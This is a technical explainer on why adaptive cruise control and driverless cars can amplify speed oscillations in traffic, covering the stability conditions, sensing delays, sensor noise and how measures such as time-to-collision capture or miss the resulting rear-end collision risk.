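# Car-following instability in automated vehicles and the risk of rear-end collisions in dense traffic

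## What car-following is and what makes it unstable

Car-following is the part of driving in which a vehicle adjusts its speed to the vehicle ahead in its lane. In congested traffic it is nearly all a driver does. Engineers have described it mathematically since the 1950s, at first for human drivers and later for software. Adaptive cruise control (ACC), a driver-assistance feature that holds a set speed and keeps a chosen time gap to the car ahead, went on sale in the 1990s, and most car models now offer it. Driverless cars ("Level 4" on the industry's scale) can drive without a human at the wheel under set conditions. The term "automated vehicle" covers both, since it means any vehicle whose software controls its speed while it follows another.

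An automated vehicle following another car may keep speeding up and slowing down instead of settling at a steady speed, and the cars behind it may amplify these changes. Whether this leads to rear-end collisions is a separate and harder question.

### One car behind another

In a queue on an urban motorway, one car (the follower) might be 10 metres behind another (the leader), with both travelling at 5 metres per second (18 km/h). The gap is the distance from the follower's front bumper to the leader's rear bumper. The time gap is the gap divided by the follower's speed, here 2 seconds. It is how long the follower would take to hit the leader if the leader stopped instantly and the follower kept its speed. Relative speed is the leader's speed minus the follower's. Here it is zero, so the gap stays constant.

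Now the leader slows to 3 metres per second. The relative speed becomes −2 metres per second, negative because the gap is shrinking. If the follower doesn't respond, it will close the 10-metre gap in five seconds. Traffic researchers call this time the time-to-collision. The follower must match the lower speed and, at the same time, reach a gap that suits it, because 10 metres at 3 metres per second is a time gap of 3.3 seconds, which encourages other drivers to cut in.

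### How the software chooses its speed

ACC typically uses a speedometer and a forward radar. According to the review *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025), studies in the mid-1990s showed that keeping a constant distance from the car ahead fails basic stability requirements, although it fits the most cars onto a road. Manufacturers mostly adopted a constant time gap instead, so the desired distance grows in proportion to speed. The international standard for ACC recommends a gap of 0.8 to 2.2 seconds, and human drivers keep 1 to 2 seconds. In a queue crawling at 5 metres per second, the standard's range is 4 to 11 metres.

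The rule that turns this aim into throttle and brake is short. Li, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging vehicle connectivity and autonomy to stabilize flow in mixed traffic conditions*, describe it as the sum of two corrections:

acceleration = k₁ × (gap − desired gap) + k₂ × relative speed

The two gains, k₁ and k₂, are positive numbers that engineers tune, and the software caps the result at what the car can physically do and passengers will tolerate. (Li and colleagues print the speed difference the other way round, which with positive gains would make the car accelerate towards a slower leader. The form above is the one that brakes.)

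Suppose k₁ is 0.1, k₂ is 0.5, the chosen time gap is 2 seconds and the software responds instantly. When the leader drops to 3 metres per second, the gap is still right, so the first correction is zero and the second is gentle braking at 1 metre per second squared. The braking fades as the speeds converge. The follower ends at 3 metres per second with a gap of 6 metres, and it never goes slower than its leader. Production controllers are more elaborate, and manufacturers do not publish them.

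A driverless car usually chooses its speed differently. Cameras, radar and, in many designs, lidar (laser ranging) feed software that tracks nearby road users, predicts where each will be over the next few seconds, and selects a path and a speed together. Following the leader is one of several considerations, so a cyclist near the kerb or a car about to merge can affect the chosen speed even when the leader's motion has not changed.

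Developers mostly keep this software private too, so outsiders infer its behavior from recordings. In *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026) used large sets of recorded trajectories to fit the same standard formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, to human and automated followers. The formula computes a car's acceleration from its speed, its gap to the car ahead and the relative speed of the two cars. Automated followers kept longer headways than human ones at low speeds and shorter headways at medium and high speeds. They were also more prone to amplify slow disturbances in most of the conditions examined. This second finding was derived from the fitted formula rather than observed directly on the road. The study also treats automated vehicles as a single class, so it doesn't show how driver assistance and driverless cars differ.

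There is good reason to expect driverless cars to follow differently from cars using adaptive cruise control (ACC). According to Korbmacher and colleagues, manufacturers tune ACC for comfort and smoothness, which results in a long delay between a change in the leader's motion and the follower's response. Some ACC systems also switch off below a minimum speed. A person supervises ACC and can brake at any moment, so a collision with ACC engaged usually involves a human lapse as well as the controller. A driverless car has to handle everything down to a standstill without that person. A track test that finds ACC unstable is therefore a reason to measure driverless cars, but it doesn't show that they are unstable too.

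### Three motions that share a name

People apply the word "instability" to at least three kinds of motion.

Traffic theorists call a follower locally stable if its spacing error shrinks to zero when the leader drives at constant speed. A locally unstable follower might oscillate between 2 and 4 metres per second indefinitely while its leader holds 3. A car that oscillates twice and then settles is still locally stable. Overdamped stability is stricter and requires the car to settle without oscillating. A driver would notice a locally unstable ACC within minutes, so presumably few reach the market.

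A disturbance may also grow as it passes along a platoon, a line of vehicles each following the one ahead, even when every car eventually settles. If the same follower, with the same rule and gains, does nothing for the first second, the gap by then is 8 metres, short of the desired 10, so the car brakes harder, at 1.2 metres per second squared. It slows slightly too far, to about 2.9 metres per second, and the gap shrinks to 5.2 metres before reopening to 6. The car settles, so it is locally stable. But its speed fell by nearly 2.1 metres per second when the leader's fell by 2, and the next car back must respond to the larger drop.

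The amplification gain is the size of a follower's speed oscillation divided by the size of its leader's. It is about 1.04 here. A platoon is string stable if its amplification gain stays at or below 1, which depends on the controller's gains, the time gap and the delay. Li and colleagues write that the stability of an individual vehicle "does not necessarily translate" into stability of the whole stream.

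Production cars can do much worse than this invented one. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which Gunter and colleagues drove a platoon of eight vehicles using ACC. A disturbance of 6 mph at the front grew to 19 mph by the back, and the last car fell below the minimum speed at which its ACC could operate. If the disturbance grew by the same percentage at each of the seven followers, it grew by about 18 percent per car.

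Rapid, small throttle and brake corrections are different from car-following instability. Distance sensors have limited accuracy, especially in bad weather or on curves. If successive readings of a steady 10-metre gap come out as 9.8, 10.3 and 9.9, a controller that treats each reading as exact will tap the throttle and brake several times a second. Passengers feel this as jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, but the car's speed and the gap barely change.

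Such corrections may affect more than comfort. In *Noise-induced stop-and-go traffic dynamics*, Korbmacher, Khound and colleagues (2025) simulated cars following a rule that, in theory, damps out every small disturbance whatever its settings, then added random error to each car's measurement of its gap. Traffic ran smoothly when the errors were small, but once they passed a threshold, the whole line began stopping and starting regularly. Traffic that is stable after small disturbances but unstable after large ones is called metastable. The simulated noise was deliberately crude, with each error independent of the last and equally large at every distance. The researchers also tried a range of noise levels instead of measuring a real sensor. They expect real errors to persist from one moment to the next and to be smaller at close range. Sensor jitter can therefore set off a wave in principle,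 but whether production sensors are noisy enough to do so remains an open question.

A single hard brake is not one of these motions. A car that brakes sharply for a pedestrian, or for a shadow that its software has misclassified, and then drives on normally has reacted only once. A stable controller can brake like that, and an unstable one can oscillate without ever braking hard, so a count of hard brakes does not measure oscillation. Hard braking is itself dangerous to the car behind, and it can also start a disturbance that a string-unstable platoon then amplifies.

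### Stop-and-go waves

A disturbance that keeps growing along a dense line of traffic becomes a stop-and-go wave, a band of slow or stationary cars that moves backwards along the road as cars join it at the rear and leave it at the front. Drivers often find no cause for it, so it is popularly called a "phantom jam". According to Li and colleagues, a wave usually begins when one driver brakes or hesitates unexpectedly, the driver behind reacts to avoid a crash, and, where headways are small, the reaction grows from car to car.

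In the best-known demonstration of this instability, published by Sugiyama and colleagues in 2008, 22 human drivers circled a 230-metre single-lane track with no obstacles, starting from even spacing. Each car had about 10.5 metres of track including its own length, which left a gap of perhaps 6 metres. After a while a wave formed by itself and kept going, and the average speed fell. The classical explanation is that drivers react late and cars take time to change speed. The noise simulations offer an alternative, and Korbmacher and colleagues acknowledge that after more than seven decades of research nobody fully understands how self-sustaining waves arise. Because human traffic is already unstable, showing that an automated platoon oscillates is not enough to show that it is worse than human traffic.

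Dense traffic leaves little room for error, mainly because the gap shrinks before the follower responds. In the queue moving at 5 metres per second, if the leader slows by 2 metres per second, one second of delay uses up 2 metres. That is half the shortest gap in the ACC standard, 4 metres, but less than a fifth of the gap at the longest setting, 11 metres. Short time gaps also make oscillations more likely to grow. Track data in the review by Korbmacher and colleagues link short settings to unstable platoons and long ones to stable platoons. A driver who picks the closest setting, perhaps to stop others cutting in, gets both a smaller margin and a larger oscillation.

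Low speed, however, makes a collision less severe. In that queue the cars close at 2 metres per second, about 7 km/h, so a collision would probably be a bump. The back edge of a wave on a fast road is more dangerous, because cars arrive there at motorway speed and meet stopped traffic.

### Striking and being struck

Rear-end collisions are common, and most are not severe. *Traffic Safety Facts 2023*, from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, puts them at 28.5 percent of police-reported crashes that year, an estimated 1.75 million out of 6.14 million. They made up 27.2 percent of crashes with injuries but only 7.2 percent of fatal ones. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes In 2024* (2026) gives a total of 6.18 million crashes for the following year, a rise that was not statistically significant. The rear-end shares cover all traffic, both human-driven and automated, and do not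 separate collisions in stop-and-go waves from collisions with cars stopped at red lights.

An automated vehicle can be either the striking vehicle or the struck vehicle in such a collision. Oscillation can make it the striking vehicle only if the gap to its leader swings so widely that, at its narrowest, the car hits the leader or is too close to respond in time when the leader next brakes. Whether this happens depends on the controller's delay, time-gap setting and braking limit, on any separate emergency-braking system and, in an ACC car, on the driver.

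An automated car can also be the one struck from behind. It may keep a safe gap to the car ahead throughout and still slow down more often, more sharply or less predictably than the driver behind expects. That driver's attention and following distance then matter as much as the software. A long gap ahead helps prevent the automated car both from hitting the car in front and from being hit from behind, because it leaves room to brake gently.

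If traffic is string unstable and each car enlarges the disturbance a little, the violent braking happens several cars back. The two vehicles that collide may then both have human drivers, and the automated car that amplified the wave might not appear in the crash report.

Theory does not settle how often any of this happens. Korbmacher and colleagues note that overdamped string stability, the strictest condition they discuss, guarantees that following cars will not collide. Failing to meet it removes that guarantee but does not make a crash likely, and a platoon can oscillate for hours without a collision. The evidence has to establish whether an automated vehicle's oscillation, either its own or one it passes back, makes either kind of collision more likely than it would be with a human driver in the same position in the queue.

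## Why a following controller oscillates and when the oscillation grows

A following vehicle can amplify its leader's speed changes even if it reacts instantly. Late reactions, slow brakes and noisy sensors make this worse, but the rule that researchers most often use to describe ACC can produce the amplification without them. Simple arithmetic is enough to work out when this happens.

### The rule and its terms

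Donà, Mattas and colleagues, in *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication*, write the rule like this:

u = kd × (leader speed − own speed) + kp × (gap − tg × own speed − standstill gap)

Here u is the acceleration the software requests. The equation is the two-part sum from the previous section with the desired gap written out. The gain on the gap error, earlier k₁, is now kp, and the gain on relative speed, earlier k₂, is now kd. The chosen time gap is tg, and the standstill gap is the distance the car keeps when traffic has stopped, usually 2 or 3 metres.

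With kd = 0.5, kp = 0.07, a time gap of 1.2 seconds and a standstill gap of 2 metres, a car in a queue moving at 5 metres per second has a target gap of 1.2 × 5 + 2 = 8 metres. If the gap is a metre short, the kp term produces braking of 0.07 metres per second squared, which no passenger would notice. If the leader is going one metre per second slower, the kd term produces braking of 0.5 metres per second squared, as much as a gap error of about 7 metres would. The car therefore matches its leader's speed fairly quickly but corrects its distance slowly.

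A larger standstill gap moves the cars further apart, but *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019) notes that it has no effect on stability.

*Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019), which reported the eight-car platoon test described earlier, fits a formula of this kind to recorded driving because manufacturers keep their control code secret. It then treats the formula's stability as a proxy for that of the code. Drawing on published fits, Donà and colleagues give realistic ranges of 0.03 to 0.10 for kp, 0.25 to 0.70 for kd and 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for the time gap. The gains in the example are near the middle of their ranges.

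Driverless cars plan a path instead of evaluating a formula like this one. The conditions below still apply to any follower whose acceleration varies smoothly with its gap, its own speed and its leader's speed, as long as it reacts without delay and stays close to steady following.

### When one car settles and when a line of cars does

Close to steady following, three numbers describe how such a car behaves. The number a is the extra acceleration it requests for each extra metre of gap, b is the change for each extra metre per second of its own speed, and c is the change for each extra metre per second of its leader's speed. For the rule above,

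a = kp, b = −(kd + kp × tg), c = kd

The car's own speed appears in both terms of the rule, so b has two parts. When the car speeds up, it closes on the leader faster and its target gap grows.

The review by Korbmacher and colleagues gives the conditions:

- The car is locally stable if a is above 0 and b is below 0.
- It settles without oscillating if, in addition, b² ≥ 4a.
- A platoon of such cars is string stable if a is above 0, b is below 0 and b² − c² ≥ 2a.

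Any positive gains and time gap meet the local condition, so a designer would have trouble violating it without some delay in the system. String stability is harder to get, and the amplification gain explains why. Suppose the leader's speed swings regularly, and let ω be 2π divided by the period of the swing in seconds. The follower ends up swinging with the same period. Li and Zhou (2025), in *Nonlinear Oscillatory Response of Automated Vehicle Car-following*, derive a response formula whose size, in the present notation, is

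gain² = (a² + c²ω²) ÷ ((a − ω²)² + b²ω²)

The gain exceeds 1 when ω² < 2a + c² − b². If the right-hand side is positive, oscillations with ω below its square root grow and faster ones shrink. No oscillation grows if the right-hand side is zero or negative, which is the string-stability condition rearranged.

So a string-unstable follower of this kind amplifies slow oscillations, which are the most common in traffic. Li and Zhou broke down by frequency the trajectories in NGSIM, a well-known set of recordings of American traffic, and found mostly oscillations with periods of 10 seconds or more.

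With kp = 0.07 and kd = 0.5, the controller settles smoothly only if b² is at least 0.28, and it is string stable only if b² − c² is at least 0.14. Whether it meets these conditions depends on the time gap.

| | Time gap 1.2 s | Time gap 2.0 s |
|---|---|---|
| b | −0.584 | −0.640 |
| b² (needs 0.28 to settle without oscillating) | 0.341 | 0.410 |
| b² − c² (needs 0.14 for string stability) | 0.091 | 0.160 |
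| Gain for an oscillation with a 48-second period | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Size of that oscillation after 20 cars | 1.8 times the original | half the original |

At 1.2 seconds, a single car settles smoothly, but oscillations with periods longer than about 28 seconds grow from one car to the next. Growth is greatest at a period of about 48 seconds, where each car's swing is 3 percent larger than that of the car ahead. Nobody in the line would feel that difference, but after 20 cars the swing has nearly doubled.

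The oscillation grows because the follower loses more distance while slowing down than its target gap shrinks, and it can recover that distance only by going slower than the leader for a while. Suppose the leader slows from 5 to 3 metres per second. With the speed term alone, a gain of 0.5 gives the follower a time constant of 2 seconds, so it loses 4 metres of gap while shedding the extra 2 metres per second. Its target gap shrinks by only 2.4 metres (1.2 × 2), which leaves it 1.6 metres too close. With both terms acting, the follower's speed dips to about 2.9 metres per second before rising back to 3.

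With a time gap of 2.0 seconds, the desired gap shrinks by 4 metres, exactly as much as the actual gap shrinks while the car slows, so the car has no lost distance to recover. This happens whenever kd × tg is at least 1. For this rule, if each car settles smoothly by itself, that condition is equivalent to overdamped string stability, the strictest condition in the review. A follower that meets the ordinary string condition but not this one damps every regular oscillation, but it may still dip slightly below its leader's speed after a sudden change.

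For this controller, the string condition simplifies to kd × tg + ½ × kp × tg² ≥ 1. The example controller meets it at time gaps of about 1.8 seconds or more. Lower gains need longer gaps. Across the realistic ranges in Donà and colleagues' simulations, the shortest string-stable time gap runs from about 1.3 seconds for the highest pair of gains to 3.3 seconds for the lowest, while the time gaps in the ACC standard go up to 2.2 seconds. *A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise control and adaptive cruise control* (2026) gives the same inequality and reports that gains fitted to commercial ACC cars in earlier work do not satisfy it.

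### Late sensing and slow pedals

The analysis so far assumes that the car measures and acts instantly. Donà and colleagues' simulations add two sources of delay. Collecting and processing the radar signal takes 0.75 to 1.5 seconds, so the car reacts to where its leader was that much earlier. The engine and brakes then need time to build up the requested acceleration, with a time constant of 0.2 to 0.5 seconds.

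The example with the 2.0-second time gap was string stable, but it becomes string unstable with a sensing delay of 1 second and a lag of 0.3 seconds. Oscillations with a period of about 38 seconds then grow by 6 percent per car and reach 3.4 times their original size after 20 cars. With the same gains, restoring string stability requires a time gap of about 2.8 seconds. For slow oscillations, a delayed gap measurement has much the same effect as a shorter time gap, because as the gap closes, the controller responds to the larger gap from a second earlier.

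Raising the gains helps only up to a point. Ma, Pagilla and Darbha (2025), in *Parasitic actuation lag limits the minimum employable time headway*, studied a car whose whole command reaches the wheels late. As above, the gains must be high enough to keep slow oscillations from growing. Quick oscillations also set an upper limit, because a strong correction that arrives late pushes at the wrong moment. To guarantee string stability, their proof keeps kd + kp × tg below 1 divided by twice the delay. With a short time gap and a long delay, the lower limit exceeds the upper one and no choice of gains satisfies both. In their analysis, the shortest workable time gap for ACC is twice the largest delay.

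Davis (2013), in *Nonlinear dynamics of autonomous vehicles with limits on acceleration*, quotes the same factor of two for a car whose acceleration builds up gradually instead of starting late, so the result doesn't depend much on how the sluggishness is modeled. The shortest time gap in the ACC standard, 0.8 seconds, allows a delay of up to 0.4 seconds, and the longest, 2.2 seconds, allows up to 1.1. In track tests reviewed by Korbmacher and colleagues, production cars had response times of 1.7 to 2.5 seconds. These times can't be compared directly with the delay limits, because a measured response time probably includes the effect of a gentle control rule as well as any true delay.

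Part of the sluggishness comes from the ACC system's low-level controller, which turns the planner's decisions about how the car should move into throttle and brake signals. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Significance of Low-level Controller for String Stability under Adaptive Cruise Control*, found that a slow low-level controller can spoil string stability even when the planner is string stable. Low gains cause this, and so does a weak throttle or brake. Many such controllers also include an integral term, which adds up past errors and keeps correcting until the sum has run down. If the car was slow to respond, the sum is large and the car overshoots. Their simulations and data from commercial cars both supported these findings. A manufacturer could therefore choose kp, kd and tg well and still sell a string-unstable car.

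A long enough delay can keep even a single car from settling into steady following. Kamath, Jagannathan and Raina (2016), in *Stability, convergence and Hopf bifurcation analyses of the classical car-following model*, analysed a model in which a driver responds to relative speed after a delay. At the edge of local stability, steady following gives way through a Hopf bifurcation to a limit cycle, an oscillation that continues at a fixed size without any push from the leader. On a motorway, such cycles would appear as congestion waves moving backwards.

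In the example with the 1.2-second time gap, the car would fail to settle only if the command reached the wheels at least about 2.3 seconds late. The same platoon was string unstable even with no delay, so an ordinary delay, though far too short to keep the car itself from settling, still matters to the cars behind it.

A car that never settles has been observed on the road. When Donà and colleagues tested three driver-assistance cars on German motorways, one could not hold a steady speed behind a leader on cruise control. Its speed varied by about 0.9 metres per second either side of the average, roughly every 27 seconds. The researchers did not diagnose the cause. A delayed command does not obviously explain it, because the simple rule with the example's gains would then oscillate about every 10 seconds. Softer gains would slow the oscillation, but sustaining it would take an even longer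 delay.

Cars on a closed ring can keep oscillating even without any delay, because no car has a steady leader. McClain and Bhadani (2025), in *Car-following Models and Congestion Control with Followerstopper on a Ring-Road*, simulated ten cars on a 100-metre ring, using the Intelligent Driver Model to represent human drivers. Stop-and-go waves formed even though the cars started evenly spaced at nearly the same speed. With a half-second delay, the waves formed much sooner and were slightly larger, but no cars collided.

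### What limits on speed and acceleration change

Under the gain formula, an oscillation can grow forever. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Traffic Wave Properties for Automated Vehicles During Traffic Oscillations via Analytical Approximations* that, under this formula, a long enough string-unstable platoon would end with cars driving backwards at unlimited speed. Real cars stop at zero speed, have a top speed, and can only accelerate and brake so hard.

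Li and Zhou calculated how those limits affect the follower's response. They replaced each limit with an equivalent gain that falls as the signal goes further past the limit, an approximation called a describing function. In their main case, the car could accelerate or brake at up to 5 metres per second squared and travel at between 0 and 20 metres per second. The results closely matched a computer simulation of the same car. The linear formula was exact while the leader's swings were small. Once the follower reached a limit, the formula overstated the size of the follower's oscillation and understated how late the follower responded. Both errors grew when the follower reached both limits.

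They also show that the limits alone cannot make a car oscillate. With both limits but no delay, a car following this rule has no limit cycle behind a leader at constant speed, at least to the accuracy of the approximation. Something that this model leaves out kept the German test car wandering.

Li and Zhou also construct a case in which the linear test wrongly classifies a stable platoon as unstable. A loaded automated truck that can accelerate or brake at only 1 metre per second squared follows a car whose acceleration swings between plus and minus 3. The truck is string unstable by the linear formula, but when its acceleration and braking limits are included, its oscillation stays smaller than the car's at every frequency.

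The case is extreme because, at the chosen frequency of one cycle every 50 seconds, the car's speed would have to swing by about 24 metres per second either side of its average, from a standstill to more than 170 km/h. The truck's smaller oscillation does not make it safer, because it swings less only by being unable to slow down as fast as the car. If the car braked at 3 metres per second squared from 15 metres per second to a stop, it would need 37.5 metres. The truck would need 112.5 metres, 75 more than the car, but a 2-second time gap gives it only 30 extra metres. A gain below 1 means that the cars behind face a smaller oscillation, but the vehicle itself can still hit the one ahead.

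In slow queues the limit on acceleration seldom matters, because an oscillating car's speed falls to zero before its acceleration reaches the limit. A car averaging 5 metres per second can vary by at most 5 metres per second either side of that average, and completing that cycle every 48 seconds takes a peak acceleration of about 0.65 metres per second squared.

### Noise, filtering and comfort

Sensor errors could set off oscillation in two ways. The first is direct, when the car reacts to errors in its own readings. In the noise simulations described earlier, Korbmacher and colleagues put 22 simulated cars on a 231-metre ring, with an average gap of about 7.5 metres. Waves appeared once the random error in the gap reading had a standard deviation of about 2.6 metres, roughly a third of the gap, and average speed fell by about 15 percent. The waves disappeared again when the standard deviation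 exceeded about 4.5 metres. Traffic in this model is metastable, a property that simulations of large disturbances explore further.

An error of a third of the gap would be large for a radar. The researchers also ran the simulation with more realistic errors, which persist and fade over about 5 seconds, and found a similar transition. But by their variance formula, the threshold in that run corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10 metres, which is more than the gap itself. So the simulations give little reason to think that noise of a realistic size directly causes waves in production cars.

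The indirect way seems more likely to matter. Designers smooth the readings to avoid constant small throttle and brake corrections. Averaging the last second of radar data removes most of the random error, but the car then acts on information that is on average half a second old. This delay reduces stability, as described above. Donà and colleagues think it likely that manufacturers also make their cars ignore small changes in the leader's speed, which makes the ride smoother but delays the response to a real slowdown.

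Low gains have the same appeal. Suppose a manufacturer halves kd in the example from 0.5 to 0.25. When the leader slows by 2 metres per second, the car now starts braking at 0.5 metres per second squared instead of 1, which makes the ride more comfortable for everyone on board. But the shortest string-stable time gap rises from 1.8 to 2.9 seconds, assuming no delay, and the drivers behind have to deal with the larger oscillation. On this account, commercial ACC cars are string unstable because customers and regulators have asked for other things, although companies could engineer them better. Korbmacher and colleagues also attribute the instability to comfort tuning in their review.

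The noise simulations suggest that smoothing may not be the best defence against noise. When the researchers made each simulated car respond a fifth more strongly, the waves disappeared at an error level that had previously produced them. They warn that stronger responses can be uncomfortable, and preliminary runs indicated that this change does not cure instability caused by delay. They consider the trade-off between comfort and stable traffic an open question.

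### Growth and collisions

The linear conditions describe small, steady oscillations in a line of identical cars. Real disturbances may be large and abrupt, and a real queue mixes car models, time-gap settings and human drivers. A platoon can therefore meet these conditions and still respond badly to an emergency stop.

Collision risk has to be calculated separately from the growth of an oscillation, even when the oscillation is small. In the earlier string-unstable platoon with the 1.2-second time gap, if the first car's speed swings between 4 and 6 metres per second every 48 seconds, the twentieth follower's speed swings between about 3.2 and 6.8, a swing 80 percent larger. Its gap varies between roughly 5 and 11 metres, and it never closes on the car ahead faster than about 0.4 metres per second, so no car is near a collision.

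Further back, the same arithmetic gives a gap of zero a little past the fiftieth car, although no car up to that point has braked harder than about 0.7 metres per second squared. The figure of fifty cars shouldn't be taken as a prediction, because linear theory stops being valid around the point where a collision becomes conceivable. Cars there would be slowing almost to a standstill in each cycle, and the formula fails once they stop. It also leaves out emergency braking and drivers taking over.

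Davis simulated the reverse case, a platoon that is string stable but still has collisions. His cars kept a 1-second time gap, responded late, and could speed up or slow down at no more than 1 metre per second squared. He added a correction based on the car's own acceleration, which helps to restore string stability, and had the leader slow from 32 metres per second to a stop at 1 metre per second squared. With too much correction, the platoon remained string stable by the linear test, but some cars collided. Davis counts a collision as soon as a car comes closer to its leader than a fixed safety margin, so some of these collisions would be near misses on a real road. He also found that no collisions occur if the cars respond instantly, kd equals 1 divided by the time gap, and kp is greater than 1 divided by the time gap squared. This holds as long as the leader stays within the same acceleration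 limits and all the cars start from steady following.

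## How relative speed and acceleration signals show instability

Outside analysts have to judge how well a production car follows another from recordings of their motion. A typical recording gives both cars' speeds and the gap between them ten times a second. They compute several measures from these data, and the same stretch of driving often ranks differently depending on the measure.

### Reading a relative-speed trace

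On a plot against time, relative speed rises through zero when the gap is smallest and falls through zero when it is largest. When the follower has settled, the line stays close to zero. If the line keeps crossing zero at regular intervals, the gap is oscillating.

The size of the swings and the time they take fix how far the gap moves. For a smooth, regular oscillation, counting every swing from its average,

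gap swing = relative-speed swing × period ÷ 2π

If relative speed oscillates by 1 metre per second either side of zero every 10 seconds, the gap varies by 1.6 metres either way. If the same oscillation takes 30 seconds, the gap varies by 4.8 metres either way, so slow oscillations are easy to underestimate on a speed plot.

Successive peaks in relative speed show whether the car is settling. If they shrink from 1.0 to 0.5 to 0.25 metres per second, the car will soon be steady, but if they stay at 0.9, it won't. Telling the two cases apart takes several cycles, and a one-minute recording of an oscillation with a 27-second period contains just over two.

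The relative speed trace also depends on the motion of both cars. In stop-and-go traffic, even a car that follows well will show swings in relative speed, because no car responds instantly to its leader. Testers can remove the leader's effect by having the lead car hold a steady speed. Otherwise, they need speed records from both cars to work out what the follower adds to the swings.

The speed records of the two cars also give the response delay. Chae and Kim (2023), in *Investigation of Following Vehicle Driving Pattern using Spectral Analysis Techniques*, shifted one car's record along the other's until the two matched best and took the shift as the delay. In 170 stretches of car-following on a Seoul expressway, the delay ranged from 0.8 to 4.2 seconds and averaged 2.1. As with the response times from track tests, some of this is probably not true delay.

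### Time-to-collision, required braking, acceleration and jerk

Crashes are too rare to count in most recordings, so researchers estimate crash risk from vehicle motion, using what are called surrogate safety measures. The most common is time-to-collision (TTC), the gap divided by the closing speed. In the earlier example, a follower 10 metres behind a leader that is 2 metres per second slower has a TTC of 5 seconds. TTC is undefined if the follower is no faster than its leader.

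The deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) is the gentlest constant braking that would keep the follower from touching a leader that holds its speed:

DRAC = closing speed² ÷ (2 × gap)

(*Reinterpreting Safety Thresholds as Neuron Spiking Thresholds* (2026) prints the formula without the 2, which doubles the result.) In the example, DRAC is 0.2 metres per second squared. A car closing at 20 metres per second on a motorway jam 100 metres ahead also has a TTC of 5 seconds, but it must brake at 2 metres per second squared, ten times as hard.

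Researchers have not agreed on a time-to-collision (TTC) threshold that marks danger. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) notes that many encounters with a TTC below 1.5 seconds end safely, and that how strongly such encounters correlate with crashes depends on the setting and the threshold. It concludes that surrogate measures such as TTC can rank encounters by severity but cannot give an absolute risk.

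Root-mean-square (RMS) acceleration is the square root of the average squared acceleration over a recording. It does not depend on the order of the readings. A minute of otherwise steady driving with one two-second brake at 3 metres per second squared has an RMS acceleration of 0.55 metres per second squared, and so does a minute of regular oscillation that peaks at 0.77. For jerk, researchers often use 1.5 metres per second cubed as the limit of comfort.

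### A slow oscillation and a fast one

The slow oscillation comes from the German test car that could not settle behind a steady leader. Donà and colleagues fitted its speed with a sine wave of 0.92 metres per second at 0.23 radians per second (the 27-second cycle), but they do not report the gap, so the 45 metres below is an assumption. The fast oscillation is hypothetical, with throttle and brake corrections that swing a car's acceleration by 1 metre per second squared either way, once a second.

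| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Speed swing | 0.92 m/s | 0.16 m/s |
| Peak acceleration | 0.21 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² |
| RMS acceleration | 0.15 m/s² | 0.71 m/s² |
| Peak jerk | 0.05 m/s³ | 6.3 m/s³ |
| Gap swing | 4.0 m | 2.5 cm |
| Lowest TTC at an average gap of 45 m | 49 s | 283 s |
| Lowest TTC at an average gap of 8 m | 7.5 s | 50 s |

Passengers would hardly notice the slow oscillation, although the gap varies by 8 metres. The fast oscillation would annoy them because its jerk is four times the comfort limit, but the gap would barely change. Screening recordings by acceleration or jerk would therefore flag only the fast oscillation, while screening by gap would flag only the slow one. Screening by time to collision would flag neither.

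At 45 metres the high TTC may be right, because no collision is near. It would be more troubling in a queue with an average gap of 8 metres, which the German tests did not cover. The same slow oscillation would shrink that gap to 4 metres in every cycle, while TTC never fell below 7.5 seconds. TTC would reach 1.5 seconds only if the average gap were about 4.2 metres, and the car would then come within 25 centimetres of its leader.

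TTC behaves this way because the closing speed is zero at the moment the gap is smallest. Chae and Kim describe the same weakness in congested traffic, where gaps and speed differences shrink together and TTC stays large. They treat every closing speed below 1 km/h as 1 km/h, which gives a value at every instant. At the 4-metre low point that value would be 14 seconds, too long to raise an alarm. The oscillation uses up room that the car would need if its leader braked, and TTC misses this because it assumes the leader won't brake.

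### Finding the amplification gain in recordings

The formula for the amplification gain requires a known controller. *Data-driven Analysis for Disturbance Amplification in Car-following Behavior of Automated Vehicles* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) instead estimates the gain directly from recorded speeds. This avoids first fitting a formula, which could lead to a wrong conclusion about stability if the fit is poor.

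Any speed record is a sum of regular waves of different frequencies, and a Fourier transform calculates how much of each it contains. If the leader's speed contains a swing of 1 metre per second at one cycle every 10 seconds, and the follower's contains 1.3 at the same frequency, the gain there is 1.3. Measurement errors make a single division unreliable, so Zhou and colleagues average many, using a standard procedure called Welch's method:

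1. Cut both records into overlapping stretches of equal length.
2. Fade each stretch out at both ends, so that the cuts do not show up as false oscillations.
3. Take the Fourier transform of each stretch.
4. At each frequency, average the leader's power, and also the power that the two cars' speeds have in common.
5. Divide the common power by the leader's power to get the gain.

Random errors in the follower's speed have no counterpart in the leader's, so they tend to cancel in the averaging.

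The researchers tested the procedure on a simulated car with a known controller, adding random speed errors of 0.1 metres per second. Over 1,000 runs of 3.5 minutes, the average estimate matched the true curve almost exactly. Estimates from single runs varied more, and the researchers used that variation to calculate the probability that the car was string stable, counting gains up to 1.06 as stable. This probability was 76 percent for a truly stable controller, 30 percent for one with a true peak gain of 1.03, and zero for one with a true peak gain of 1.11. The method therefore detects strong amplification reliably but has trouble with mild amplification, which still builds up along a platoon.

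Slow oscillations are the hardest to measure. The stretches in that check lasted 12 seconds, less than half a cycle of the German car's oscillation. Longer stretches separate slow frequencies better but leave fewer stretches to average.

Zhou and colleagues then analysed 2.6 hours of recordings from a platoon of five production cars with ACC on a test track. All four followers amplified disturbances, and the worst had a gain of nearly 1.5. The amplification was mostly below 0.5 cycles per second, a range that Li and Zhou consider wide enough to cover real traffic oscillations. Gains were also high above 4 cycles per second, and the researchers suspect slow throttles and brakes are the cause. Measurement error could also be responsible, because at 5 cycles per second, the fastest oscillation that ten readings a second can represent, an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared changes the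 speed by only 0.03 metres per second.

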